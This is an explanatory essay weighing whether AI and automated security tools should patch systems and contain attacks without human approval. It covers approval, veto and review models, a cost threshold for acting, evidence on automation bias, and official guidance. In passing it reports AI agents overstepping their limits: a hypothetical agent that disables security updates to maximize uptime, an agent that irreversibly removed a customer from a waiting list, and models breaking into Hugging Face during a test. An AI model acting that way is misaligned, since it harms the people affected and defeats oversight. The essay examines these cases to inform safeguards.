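# Autonomous cyber defense and the case for letting AI patch and respond without approval

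## What automated defenses do and where a person approves

Autonomous cyber defense is the protection of computers and networks by software that acts without a person approving each action. *Approval* here means a person's decision to allow a particular action before it takes effect, so a defense is still autonomous if people set its rules in advance and review its log afterward. Such software may search programs for security flaws, write corrected code, install it, or cut a suspect machine or account off from the network.

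Some of this work is repair, which removes flaws from software, and some is response, which deals with an intruder who is already inside. A person approves at different points in each, as the two invented cases below show, first for repair and then for response.

### From flaw to fix

Suppose a small company sells appointment-booking software to medical clinics. Each clinic runs the program on its own server, and patients use it over the web. One page looks up an appointment by its number, but the programmers forgot to check that visitors enter a number. A visitor who types a piece of database code instead gets back the name of every patient. The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner has not allowed. The piece of code is an *exploit*, an input or program that uses a vulnerability. The flaw is a *zero-day* while no fix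 is available, and an *n-day* once it is public and has a fix that some clinics have not installed.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) is a US body that helps researchers and software companies handle such reports. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the life of a flaw into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness and deployment. In the clinic case, a researcher finds the flaw and reports it to the company with a *proof of vulnerability*, an input that triggers the flaw and so shows that it is real. The company's staff reproduce the flaw and rank it against their other work. Then a person or a program writes a *patch*, a change to software that removes a vulnerability. Here, a few lines that reject anything not made of digits would be enough.

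At this stage, a person may have to give approval for the first time, by accepting the code. A maintainer, the programmer responsible for that part of the product, reads the change and either merges it or sends it back. Automatic tests usually run first, but a patch can pass them without fixing the flaw. For example, a patch might reject only the quotation mark in the researcher's input. It would stop that input and pass every booking test, but an attacker who doesn't need quotation marks could still get in. A patch that passes every available automatic test is called a *plausible patch*, whether or not it is correct. Producing patches that pass the available tests but fail on inputs the tests don't cover is called *patch overfitting*.

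The company then has to approve the release. It picks a version to carry the patch, checks that version against the clinics' various setups, and publishes it with an advisory. Attackers also learn from the publication that there is a vulnerability and roughly where it is. This makes them more likely to build exploits for it, so the clinics' risk usually goes up on the day the patch is published.

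A separate organization decides whether to install the patch. CERT/CC's table of roles assigns deployment to the deployer alone, here whoever runs the clinic's computers. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists what that person may do first: rank the patch, schedule it, download it, confirm that it is authentic, and test it. It also lists good reasons to wait. Other software may depend on the old version, staff may need training, or a manufacturer may have to certify the change on equipment that affects human safety. Installing quickly gives attackers less time but raises the chance of breaking something. Testing first lowers that chance but gives attackers more time, takes staff time, and can still miss the problem.

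As the last step, someone has to restart the service or reboot the server, because a new file on the disk often doesn't affect a program that is already running. Patients can't book for the minutes this takes, and owners put it off. Souppaya and Scarfone mention machines that may reboot only during a monthly maintenance outage, where an installed patch could have no effect for weeks. After the restart, the operator still has to verify that the patch took effect and keep checking that nobody has removed it or restored the old version from a backup.

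An organization with thousands of machines usually patches them in a *staged rollout*, releasing the change to successively larger groups and checking for problems between groups. The first, small group is the *canary*, where faults can appear before the change reaches the other machines. Staging limits the *blast radius*, the number and importance of the systems that one wrong action can harm. If the change causes faults in the canary, the operator can attempt a *rollback*, which returns a system to its state before the change. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend using a canary even in an emergency, for a few minutes to a few hours, with the main rollout in the following hours or days.

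The clinic can also use a web application firewall before any patch exists. This filter inspects traffic on its way to a web program and blocks requests that match its rules. Such a rule is a *mitigation*, a measure that makes a vulnerability harder to exploit without removing it. OWASP's *Virtual Patching Cheat Sheet*, from a nonprofit that publishes web security guidance, describes a case much like the clinic's, in which a shopping-cart add-on has a field that should hold only whole numbers and a rule blocks everything else. Because the faulty code remains, an attack that bypasses the filter can still succeed.

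A person separately approves blocking, because a rule can produce a *false positive*, which means it treats a harmless event as an attack. For example, a real patient's browser might send the booking number in an odd format. OWASP therefore advises first running a new rule in a mode that only logs what it would have blocked. It also advises agreeing on a fast review procedure before any emergency, while people have time to discuss it.

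### From alert to containment

Now suppose the clinic was slow. An attacker came in through the booking page, found a receptionist's password on the server, and is using it to log in to other machines and encrypt their files for ransom.

Most sizable organizations run endpoint detection and response software on their computers and servers, which records what each machine is doing and looks for signs of attack. Automated response has been part of the concept for years. *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), the memo that told US federal agencies to adopt these tools, defines them as monitoring combined with "rules-based automated response and analysis capabilities."

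The alerts go to a security operations center, the in-house or contracted team that watches an organization's systems for attacks. *To SOC or not to SOC?*, by David S of the UK National Cyber Security Centre, describes a central tool that gathers and compares logs, applies rules and issues alerts, which analysts then sort. Most are false alarms. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) puts the share at up to 80 percent in one passage and 90 percent in another, and a more exact figure is probably not possible across so many different organizations. When an alert proves real, the staff declare an incident and decide how to respond.

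The first step is usually *containment*, which means cutting off a machine, account or connection to stop an attack from spreading. A tool can carry out any of the few common containment actions in seconds.

- **Quarantine a file.** The software stops a suspicious program and locks its file away where nothing can run it. If the file was harmless, one program stops working until someone restores it.
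- **Isolate a machine.** The machine loses nearly all its network connections. In Microsoft's version it keeps a link to the security service, so that staff can still investigate it. A wrongly isolated laptop inconveniences one person, while a wrongly isolated booking server closes the front desk.
- **Disable an account.** The receptionist's password stops working everywhere, for the attacker and the receptionist alike. Microsoft also offers a narrower action that blocks the account's activity on protected machines and leaves the account itself switched on.
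- **Block an address or domain.** Machines can no longer exchange traffic with a given internet address or site name. Red Canary's *Response Actions for Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, a security company's product documentation, includes bans that apply across a whole organization, so one mistaken entry can cut every employee off from a supplier's site.

A person can start these actions by hand. Microsoft's console puts buttons for isolating and containing a machine at the top of that machine's page. The company also sells a feature called automatic attack disruption that starts such actions automatically. It combines signals from machines, accounts and email into a single incident, identifies which of them the attacker controls, and contains those.

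NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) suggests that organizations consider letting their tools perform some containment automatically, such as quarantining malware or moving an infected machine to an isolated network. It recommends that staff also be able to choose containment actions manually. It also suggests that an organization could authorize its internet or cloud provider to act automatically on its behalf, for instance against a flood of junk traffic meant to knock the organization offline.

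### Approval, veto and review

People can stand in three different relations to an automatic action, and arguments about "human oversight" often run them together.

Under *approval before the action*, the software does not act on a threat until a person approves. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes such a setting for suspicious files. The software investigates, proposes a remedy and puts it in a queue. If nobody responds within seven days, the proposal expires, which has the same effect as a refusal.

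Under a *time-limited veto*, silence lets the action go ahead. A tool might announce that it will isolate the booking server in ten minutes, and then do so unless the analyst on duty cancels. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend a weaker version for routine patches, in which users can delay installation but not refuse it. Once a grace period ends, the organization forces the installation, if necessary by denying network access to machines that lack the patch.

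Under *review afterward*, the software acts first and people look at the result, as with attack disruption. A yellow banner on the incident's page shows staff what the software did. After they finish investigating, they can re-enable the account or release the machine, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*. Doing so restores access but does not recover the appointments missed that morning.

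Human oversight can work differently in practice than on paper. If a clinic has ten minutes to veto an action at three in the morning and nobody is on night duty, people can only review the action afterward. An analyst who approves four hundred proposals a shift is probably not examining each one. For reasons like these, some authors divide the scale more finely. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out five levels of autonomy and three human roles, and would choose among them based on an action's consequences, reversibility, urgency, verifiability, and exposure to an adversary.

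### Autonomous at one step, supervised at the next

People approve individual steps, so one step can be autonomous when the next is not. If an AI system writes a patch for a clinic's booking software overnight, a maintainer merges it in the morning and the clinic's technician installs it on Friday, only the writing is autonomous. With browser updates, usually only the installation is autonomous, because programmers write and review the code and the browser then installs it without asking the user.

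A single product can require approval for some actions and not for others. At Microsoft's "semi" automation level, some or all file removals wait for a person's approval. But according to Microsoft's setup instructions, attack disruption still acts on those machines without manual approval, and an administrator who wants to exempt a group of machines must set that group to no automated response at all. So at a clinic using the "semi" level, the software could need approval to delete a file but could take the computer that holds it off the network without approval.

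Researchers have also built systems that act without any human approval. In the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, run by the US military research agency DARPA, seven finalists' machines competed for nearly twelve hours to find flaws in unfamiliar software and to write and deploy patches, according to the agency's summary, *CGC*. A program that finds vulnerabilities, proves them and writes patches without human help is called a *cyber reasoning system*. DARPA built the network for the contest and connected it to nothing else, so a bad patch could lower a team's score but could not disrupt any outside organization.

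### Defenses that already act alone

Much of cyber defense has run without approval for so long that hardly anyone thinks of it as autonomous. Spam filters divert mail before anyone sees it, antivirus programs immediately quarantine files they identify as malicious, and browsers update themselves. All of these make mistakes, but people can usually recover a message from the junk folder or a file from quarantine. That safeguard applies less well to browser updates, because a bad one can reach a very large number of people. Browser makers commonly release updates in stages to limit that risk.

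Automated defenses have also come to do more without approval. Microsoft's default setting for business customers who signed up before August 16, 2020 required approval for remedies on all files, while those who signed up from that date on started with full automation. *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, a post by the Microsoft employee israelcohen (2021), announced the same change the following January for existing customers who had opted into preview versions.

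In support of the newer default, Microsoft reports that over a year, customers on full automation had 40 percent more high-confidence malware samples removed than customers on lower settings. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because customers can choose their own settings, and those who choose full automation may differ in other ways. Part of the gap could also come from the design, since a removal that needs approval never happens if nobody approves it within seven days. The figure also leaves out harmless files removed by mistake, which approval exists to prevent.

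Few people want to go back to approving each decision to block a spam message. The dispute is over which other actions software should be allowed to take without approval, such as installing a patch that no person has read, or restarting a clinic's booking server at noon because it estimates that waiting would be riskier.

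## The case for acting without approval

The argument for letting software defend a network without approval is older than today's AI. Mike Walker, who ran DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, made it to reporters two weeks before the final, as Pellerin (2016) reported for the US Defense Department's news service. Walker said intruders could use an unknown flaw for an average of 312 days before anyone discovered it, and vendors then took a median of 24 days to patch it. He wanted machines that would "make their own risk-equity decisions about when to field a patch" and cut the timeline from about a year to minutes or seconds. Under his proposal, machines would decide when to put a patch into service, which is the decision the clinic's technician makes.

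Those figures support the proposal less than they seem to. They add up to roughly 336 days, since one is an average and the other a median, and for 312 of those days no defender knew there was anything to approve. Faster discovery would therefore save far more time than dropping approval. In *Machine vs. Machine*, Walker expected that the first generation of machines would not be able to defend production networks. He compared them to the self-driving vehicles in DARPA's 2004 race, which weren't ready for the highway.

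Today, people who argue for letting AI act without approval usually make five claims: attackers act faster than people can approve a response, delay is harmful, the software is accurate enough, its mistakes do little damage and are easy to undo, and approval has already become a formality.

### Speed and the price of waiting

The UK's security minister, Dan Jarvis (2026), said in *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, "We cannot fight a machine-speed threat with human-speed bureaucracy." Jarvis, who is not a vendor, wants a national system that finds and addresses vulnerabilities autonomously. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a plan for one, called Cyber Shield, in July 2026. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the agency thinks attackers with AI can already cut reconnaissance and the search for flaws from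 weeks to minutes. The agency also concedes that no system can yet fix vulnerabilities fully autonomously.

An attacking program can overwhelm the people who approve defensive actions even if it is no cleverer than a skilled intruder. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) argues that AI agents need to excel at only one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication. A mediocre attack on ten thousand clinics at once would produce more requests for approval than their staff could read.

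Companies that sell automated defenses argue most bluntly for removing human approval. In *Autonomous AI Defense* (2026), Curt Aubley, chief executive of Sevii, wants AI to detect and fix threats "without waiting for human approval at every step." Sevii sells a tool that does this. Francis deSouza of Google Cloud, which also sells such defenses, told a security conference in March 2026 that a human in the loop was "just too slow" against an attack by AI agents. Two customers for such tools largely agreed, according to IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026). Emma Smith, Vodafone's security chief, said that human approval was no long-term solution for large operations. Shaun Khalfan, PayPal's security chief, made a much narrower claim than Aubley, saying that PayPal had already dropped human approval in "some high-confidence use cases." Their agreement counts for more than a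 seller's because Vodafone and PayPal would be harmed if a tool wrongly blocked their customers.

MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, disputes this premise in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), arguing that self-spreading attacks were this fast long before AI and that the defenses against them don't require AI either.

Hospitals are the usual example of the harm caused by slow patching. Health care takes 491 days on average to patch software, Jennifer Roberts told Air & Space Forces Magazine in *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*. Roberts works for ARPA-H, the US health research agency that helped fund the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA's 2025 contest for AI patching systems. A US health official put the cost of the 2024 ransomware attack on the hospital chain Ascension at up to $1.6 billion, according to The Record's *AI Cyber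 Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025). Both numbers are alarming, but neither measures the harm caused by requiring approval. A hospital that takes 491 days is probably short of staff or waiting for a manufacturer to certify the change, and dropping the approval step would not eliminate most of that delay.

### Accuracy and the cost of a mistake

Supporters of this view say more about speed than about accuracy. In DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the agency's director, Stephen Winchell, calls current ways of finding and patching flaws slow, expensive and dependent on a limited workforce. The competing systems submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, at about $152 per task, and patched 43 of the 63 flaws the organizers had planted. In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode about the contest, Winchell describes the problem as "beyond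 human scale." These are good reasons to have machines write patches, but Winchell does not argue in either statement for installing a patch that no person has read. DARPA was also telling the maintainers of the affected projects about the real flaws the systems found.

AFCEA's *The Intent Architect*, a 2026 prize essay by the technology journalist David Geer, argues for installing such patches immediately when an attack threatens. It says the contest's patches come with mathematical proofs that they fix the bug without breaking the system. Such proofs would nearly settle the claim about accuracy for repair, but DARPA's account of the results doesn't mention them.

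Geer proposes that a commander state an intent in advance, such as keeping core services up 99.9 percent of the time while instantly isolating any machine that shows unauthorized movement through the network. These goals conflict when the suspicious machine runs a core service. The 0.1 percent allowance comes to less than nine hours of downtime a year, and the software would have to decide whether the alert justified using some of it.

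The claim that mistakes do little harm is most convincing for ordinary office machines. In SecurityWeek's *Sevii Targets AI-Speed Attacks With Preemptive Autonomous Defense*, Aubley describes how Sevii's tool handles a laptop that seems compromised. It isolates the laptop, disables the account, forces a password reset, removes the malicious processes, checks the machine again and releases it. The whole sequence takes two to fifteen minutes, which is all the owner loses if the laptop was clean.

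Aubley, one of the most outspoken sellers of autonomous defense software, still wants human approval for actions on more important machines. The article that urges readers to take AI "off the leash" also has staff approve isolating, restarting or patching high-value systems, so the software could not cut off a hospital's records server on its own. Aubley's SC Media column, *How autonomous defense and remediation stands up to AI cyber threats*, calls for a response "without a human in the loop" but makes the same exception.

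### Approval as a formality

If overloaded approvers no longer examine each request, asking them adds delay and very little safety.

Anthropic, which sells the coding assistant Claude Code, has published the most direct measurement of how well people catch dangerous commands when asked to approve them. Claude Code used to ask users by default to approve individual commands, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. The company therefore also hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers caught it, while an automatic checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers blocked about 17 percent of the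 dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after fifty or more requests.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, and the testers may have cared less than an analyst guarding a real hospital because they were not working on their own projects. I still expect some of the effect to carry over, but the experiment compared a tired person with a separate program built only to block dangerous actions. It is evidence for replacing one check with a better one, whereas a containment tool that acts on its own verdict has no second check. Users also rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that people push back when the question is broader than a single command. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

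Evidence on code review is closer to the maintainer's decision about a patch. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of AI-written code for public software projects. Between the earliest and latest tenth of reviews, ordered by each reviewer's experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent and comments per review fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Yu and colleagues could not rule out that the AI's code had improved. Even in the latest tenth, most reviews did not result in approval.

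*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes oversight of each action as "already showing strain," and cites Microsoft's suggestion that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person. People would then review fewer actions and give each one more attention, but those actions would still need approval.

Habit also makes one popular test for dropping approval unreliable. The test is how often reviewers agree with the AI, and agreement rises when reviewers stop looking. Randall Degges of Snyk, which sells security tools for software developers, told IT Brew that a firm should log the AI's decisions, have a person judge whether they would have made the same ones, and remove the person as agreement nears 100 percent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure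 to deliver, and that a tool should not treat it as a wish to delegate.

### When acting at once pays

A simple rule connects the five claims. Suppose an alert comes in, and the software can either isolate the suspect machine now or ask first. Let *q* be the probability that the attack is real, *L* the loss avoided by acting now instead of after approval, and *C* the cost of a wrongful action. Acting now gains *L* with probability *q* and costs *C* with probability 1 − *q*, so it pays on average when

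*qL* > (1 − *q*)*C*

Moving the terms with *q* to one side gives *q*(*C* + *L*) > *C*, and therefore

*q* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

In a hypothetical case, wrongly isolating an office laptop costs $100 in lost work. If the attack is real, waiting for approval lets the intruder reach other machines and costs an extra $4,900 on average. The software should therefore isolate the laptop without waiting if the chance of a real attack is above 100/5,000, or 2 percent, even though the alert may very probably be false.

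Wrongly cutting off a hospital's records server sends its staff back to paper, which might cost $1 million, while a successful attack might cost $50 million. *L* is only the part of that $50 million loss that waiting for approval would add. If an analyst on duty answers within ten minutes, and that delay decides the outcome in one attack out of fifty, *L* is $1 million and the threshold is 50 percent. If the alert comes at night and nobody will see it until morning, the delay might decide half of all attacks. *L* is then $25 million, and the threshold drops below 4 percent.

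So the same server can need approval by day and autonomy by night, and hiring a night analyst is partly a substitute for autonomy. The night figure also shows how much the rule depends on *C*. The rule would disconnect the records server at night even if only one alert in ten were real. Most hospitals would refuse, probably because $1 million understates the harm when doctors can't see their patients' medication records. Roberts pointed out, in discussing cyberattacks, that even a few minutes' delay in care can have drastic consequences, and wrongly isolating a server also delays care.

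The rule so far assumes that the approver would stop every wrongful action. If the approver stops only a share *r* of them, asking first saves only *rC*, and the threshold becomes *rC* / (*rC* + *L*). With Anthropic's 13.6 percent as *r*, purely for illustration, the daytime threshold for the server falls from 50 percent to about 12 percent. The formality argument thus lowers the threshold for acting alone without making the software's verdict more accurate.

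The comparison is slightly different for patches, because a patch can be wrong even when the flaw is real. Let *a* be the chance that an attack arrives during the wait and the patch would stop it, and *p* the chance that the patch breaks something review would have caught. Installing at once is better when *aL* > *pC*. A patch that merely passes the tests may have a lower *a*, a higher *p*, or both.

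Each quantity can be checked against experience. Comparing records of how fast intruders move with how long approval takes helps estimate *L*. The error rates of automated containment and blocking help estimate *q*. DARPA's contests, studies of faulty patches and the record of AI patching in use help estimate *a* and *p*. Past outages show how large *C* can get, and staged rollout is meant to limit it.

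The rule also treats each decision as separate, but a single error can hit many systems at once, and the losses then don't average out over a year as they would with many small, unrelated mistakes. Isolating one clean laptop costs $100, but a faulty detection rule that isolates all 5,000 laptops in a company costs far more than $500,000, because nobody can borrow a colleague's machine and the help desk is cut off too.

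An attacker can also influence *q*. An attacker who learns what triggers isolation could fake those signs on the records server and make the hospital's own software take it offline. The share of past alerts that were real is a poor guide when an attacker can stage false ones, and the attacker has every reason to target the machine with the highest *C*.

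## The case for human approval and the case for autonomy within limits

Most people who want to keep human approval are happy to let machines find flaws and write fixes, but they want someone to look at each change before it reaches a working system. In Techstrong Learning's webinar *Should You Allow Fully Autonomous AI Remediation?* (2026), engineers from Xint, which sells AI vulnerability discovery, propose using AI to cut the time for finding and ranking flaws from hours to minutes while a security engineer approves every patch. Others would let software act immediately where a mistake would do little harm and people could undo it, and would require approval for everything else.

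### What an approver can add

One job for an approver is to catch patches that look right but don't correctly fix the vulnerability. In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, Wheeler tells developers not to assume that AI can correctly fix every vulnerability, and cites a 2026 benchmark on which AI systems produced correct fixes roughly half the time.

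Better models may not remove this problem entirely. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, argues that neither a program nor its formal specification ever fully describes what people want from the program. Suppose an AI system finds that any receptionist at the clinic can open any patient's appointments. The code would look the same whether this was a flaw or how the front desk was meant to work. A patch that restricted access might pass every security test and leave the receptionists unable to check anyone in.

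The people who run a system also know what depends on it. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn't* (2026), an article sponsored by the automation company Tines, describes an AI agent that recommends disabling a service account (a login that programs use) after suspicious activity on it. This account is used to process payments. The agent could be right about the intruder and still stop customers from paying, because a risk score doesn't show which processes need the account.

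A tool can learn some of this. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* found that the general-purpose model in its assistant, CyberAlly, made inaccurate assumptions about security events until it was retrained on relevant logs and written procedures. But retraining only helps with what has been recorded, and many organizations have no record of details like the old desktop computer in a back office that runs the pharmacy's label printer.

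Organizations have long managed these risks through change management, in which staff propose a change, work out what it might break, schedule it, seek approval and prepare a way to undo it. Techstrong Learning's speakers say that letting an AI agent install code by itself breaks with decades of this practice. That is true of a new patch to a complicated system, but change management also commonly includes routine changes that managers approve once, as a type, and staff then make without asking again. The practice therefore also gives some support to autonomy within limits.

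Approval also gives people one chance to stop an error before software copies it to every machine. If the approver misses the error, the patch spreads as widely as it would have without approval, unless a canary test on a few machines reveals the problem first.

Finally, somebody has to answer for the result. TechTrenches' *AI Finds the Holes*, a newsletter article, says that a reported flaw is a claim that needs a person's name on it, and that the model that made the claim can't sign it off. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, likewise tells cyber defenders that a human should remain accountable for outcomes. But a signature doesn't improve the patch if the person signed without understanding it. An organization could also hold someone responsible for the rules under which the software acts, without asking that person to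 approve each action.

### Cutting the delay without dropping approval

Supporters of approval can agree that slow patching is dangerous but deny that approval makes it slow. Leano (2026), in *Xint's Auto-Remediation Approach*, says Xint's process often needs less than 30 minutes of human time per fix, including checks after the patch, for work that used to take days or weeks. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but even if the true figure were several hours, approval would be a small part of the delay. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI-driven threats push CISOs toward machine-led security, Kai finds* reports that 60 percent of organizations in a survey by Kai, another security vendor, took more than a week to fix critical vulnerabilities.

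Much of that week may be spent on a different kind of waiting. SC Media describes tickets that pass from team to team, stall in queues and come back with requests for clarification. An organization could cut some of those transfers, hire more reviewers, retire systems it no longer needs, and block the exploit with a filter rule while a person reads the patch.

Each of these remedies has limits.

- **Staffing.** At half an hour each, 1,000 fixes take 500 hours, or about three months of one engineer's working time. Hard fixes probably take longer. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, argue that judging a patch for a complex flaw often takes as much understanding as writing a good one. If so, approving such patches saves little labor over having people write them.
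- **Simpler systems.** Schwartz (2023), in *The Road to Autonomous Cloud Security Remediation*, recalls a time when a typical company had one or two applications and an engineer could log in to a server and fix a flaw directly. In practice, Schwartz says, no one did. He co-founded a company that had an interest in telling the story this way, but he is probably right that simplicity alone doesn't get patches installed.
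- **Temporary mitigations.** People forget them. Red Hat's *Navigating AI vulnerability discovery and achieving operational resilience* warns that when the vendor's fix arrives weeks later, staff may no longer know which systems received a workaround or how they planned to undo it. Red Hat, which sells automation software, suggests making the patch a required step in the same automated workflow.

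This reply to the speed argument is much stronger for patching than for responding to attacks. Half an hour of review hardly matters for a patch that would otherwise take a week, but it can give an intruder with a stolen password enough time to reach the next machine.

### How often approvers miss errors

Approval is useful only if the approver sometimes rightly disagrees with the software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that audit code using scanning tools, summarizes earlier research on people and distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as isolating a clean server because the tool recommends it. In an error of omission, the person misses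 a problem that the tool didn't flag.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured the first kind among medical experts, who judged whether the proportion of tumor cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25 percent. They gave their own estimate and then saw the AI's. In 560 assessments, they switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 38, an automation bias rate of about 7 percent. Time pressure didn't change how often this happened, but it seemed to make the errors larger.

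The seven percent figure measures something different from the Anthropic experiment, in which most testers let a dangerous command through. The 560 assessments include many in which the AI gave no wrong advice to resist, so the rate must be higher among cases where the expert was right and the AI was wrong. The experts also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, while Anthropic's testers only had to click on a request. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome.

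Security analysts sometimes overrule an AI. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion that drafted verdicts on alerts in a security operations center. On seven tickets, the companion labeled the activity malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. The researchers judged only one to be a clear error by the companion. In that case, a computer had contacted a harmless website that reports a visitor's internet address. Password-stealing malware also uses such sites, so the alert linked to a page about one such malware program as background. The companion treated the background as evidence and reported the program as present on the computer, although it had also noted finding no matching activity there.

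The other six were judgment calls, and five of them were about how much weight to give an internet address's clean reputation when the pattern of traffic looked suspicious. A tool allowed to isolate machines on its own verdict could have done so in all seven cases. The researchers reasonably take the disagreements as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant. But a wrong verdict that the analyst accepted would not appear as a disagreement, so the seven tickets can't show how many errors got through.

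Organizations can also make careless approval harder. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less blindly on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations can increase over-reliance, though they help when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A security team could therefore hide the software's verdict until the analyst records their own, at least for important servers. This takes more of the analyst's time, so it suits a team that receives ten requests a day better than one that receives four hundred.

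### Acting at once where harm is small

If careful approval is scarce, it makes sense to reserve it for the actions that need it most. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance for cyber defenders would limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible." It allows AI to carry out several prepared response plans at machine speed during simultaneous incidents, while people oversee high-impact decisions and review the AI's proposals in uncertain cases.

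*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the US agencies CISA and NSA and their counterparts in Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends classifying each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. It advises organizations to require human approval where errors would have serious consequences, such as when resetting systems or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, and should never leave that decision to the AI agent.

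The table sorts six actions along these lines and adds urgency as a factor. The ratings are rough, and another organization might reasonably change some of them.

| Action | Harm if it is a mistake | What people can undo | Urgency in an attack | Side of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine a file on an office computer | One program stops working | Nearly everything | High | Act at once |
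| Isolate an office laptop | One person loses working time | The isolation, but not the lost time | High | Act at once |
| Disable an account that processes payments | Customers can't pay | The block, but not the lost sales | High | Approval, unless the service's owners have agreed conditions in advance |
| Install a new patch on a clinic's booking server | Bookings fail or data is damaged | Usually the patch, but not always the damage | High if attackers are using the flaw, otherwise moderate | Approval, with a filter rule in the meantime |
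| Isolate a hospital's records server | Doctors can't see medication records | The isolation, but not harm to patients | High | Approval |
| Restore a database from an old backup | Newer records disappear | Possibly nothing | Low once the intruder is contained | Approval |

Few people would argue about the first two rows or the last. The payment account and the records server are harder to decide, because a wrong action and a slow one can both cause serious harm. Sorting by harm and reversibility doesn't show which risk is larger, so an organization would still need the threshold rule.

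The last row also makes rollback harder to rely on as a safeguard. The Australian guidance asks for human approval before system restoration or data rollback, which it treats as destructive or irreversible changes. Reconnecting a laptop destroys nothing, but restoring a database to Monday's state erases appointments entered on Tuesday. An organization could therefore let software make a change without approval but require a person to approve undoing it.

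Vendors set similar limits, including some who talk mostly about speed. Richter (2026), in *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities*, makes transparency and verification conditions for autonomous repair. A year earlier, Richter had warned that "slow defenders get left behind," in a statement from Mondoo, the company he co-founded. Mondoo's product fits both views. According to *Introducing agentic vulnerability patching using Ansible*, an engineer reviews and approves a fix the first time, and the software can reapply it without approval if the same vulnerability returns to that system. This narrow permission is sensible, although the system may have changed since the engineer's review.

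Governments are more cautious. The joint guidance says organizations should use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out most patching of important servers. The guidance for cyber defenders calls for approval of "high impact or state-changing actions." Taken literally, that phrase would forbid much of what the same document allows, since isolating even a single laptop changes its state. The joint guidance is mainly about agents built on large language models, so it may not apply to older security products that follow fixed rules.

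Official advice also treats the limits as adjustable. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended that organizations start with lower-risk uses and extend autonomy only as confidence grows and safeguards mature. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says an organization shouldn't deploy an agent whose actions it can't understand, monitor or contain, Greenberg reported for the news site DIGIT.

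### Cases the limits don't foresee

People have to set the limits before they know which cases will arise. A company may class every laptop as low-risk and then learn that one of them was running the warehouse's door locks. Broad instructions don't solve this. In an example from the joint guidance, an AI agent told to maximize uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots. An agent with the uptime goal Geer proposes could make the same mistake.

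The usual default is caution, and the joint guidance says that an agent should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. This works well for a patch, which can usually wait until morning. During an attack, however, stopping benefits the intruder. Tines's article therefore recommends that security staff and service owners agree in advance what happens when the evidence is incomplete or the designated approver can't be reached, and adds that silence should not become "accidental permission." But if the agent never acts without a reply, an attacker who strikes at three in the morning has a good chance of facing no automated response.

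Reversibility is also a difficult test to apply. A technician can reconnect a hospital's records server in minutes, so a designer might label the isolation reversible, but a patient who received the wrong drug while the records were unavailable may not recover. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a much milder case, in which an AI agent carrying out a user's request removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The agent wasn't a security tool, but in both examples the test has to cover the effects on people as well as the state of the computer.

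Despite these problems, the limits can still separate the many easy cases from the rest, and an organization that applies them badly may do no worse than one whose overloaded staff approve everything. But the limits require an organization to know its own systems, which is the same knowledge that supporters of approval say the tools lack.

### What practitioners permit today

The available surveys of practitioners come from companies that sell security products, and their results differ a good deal.

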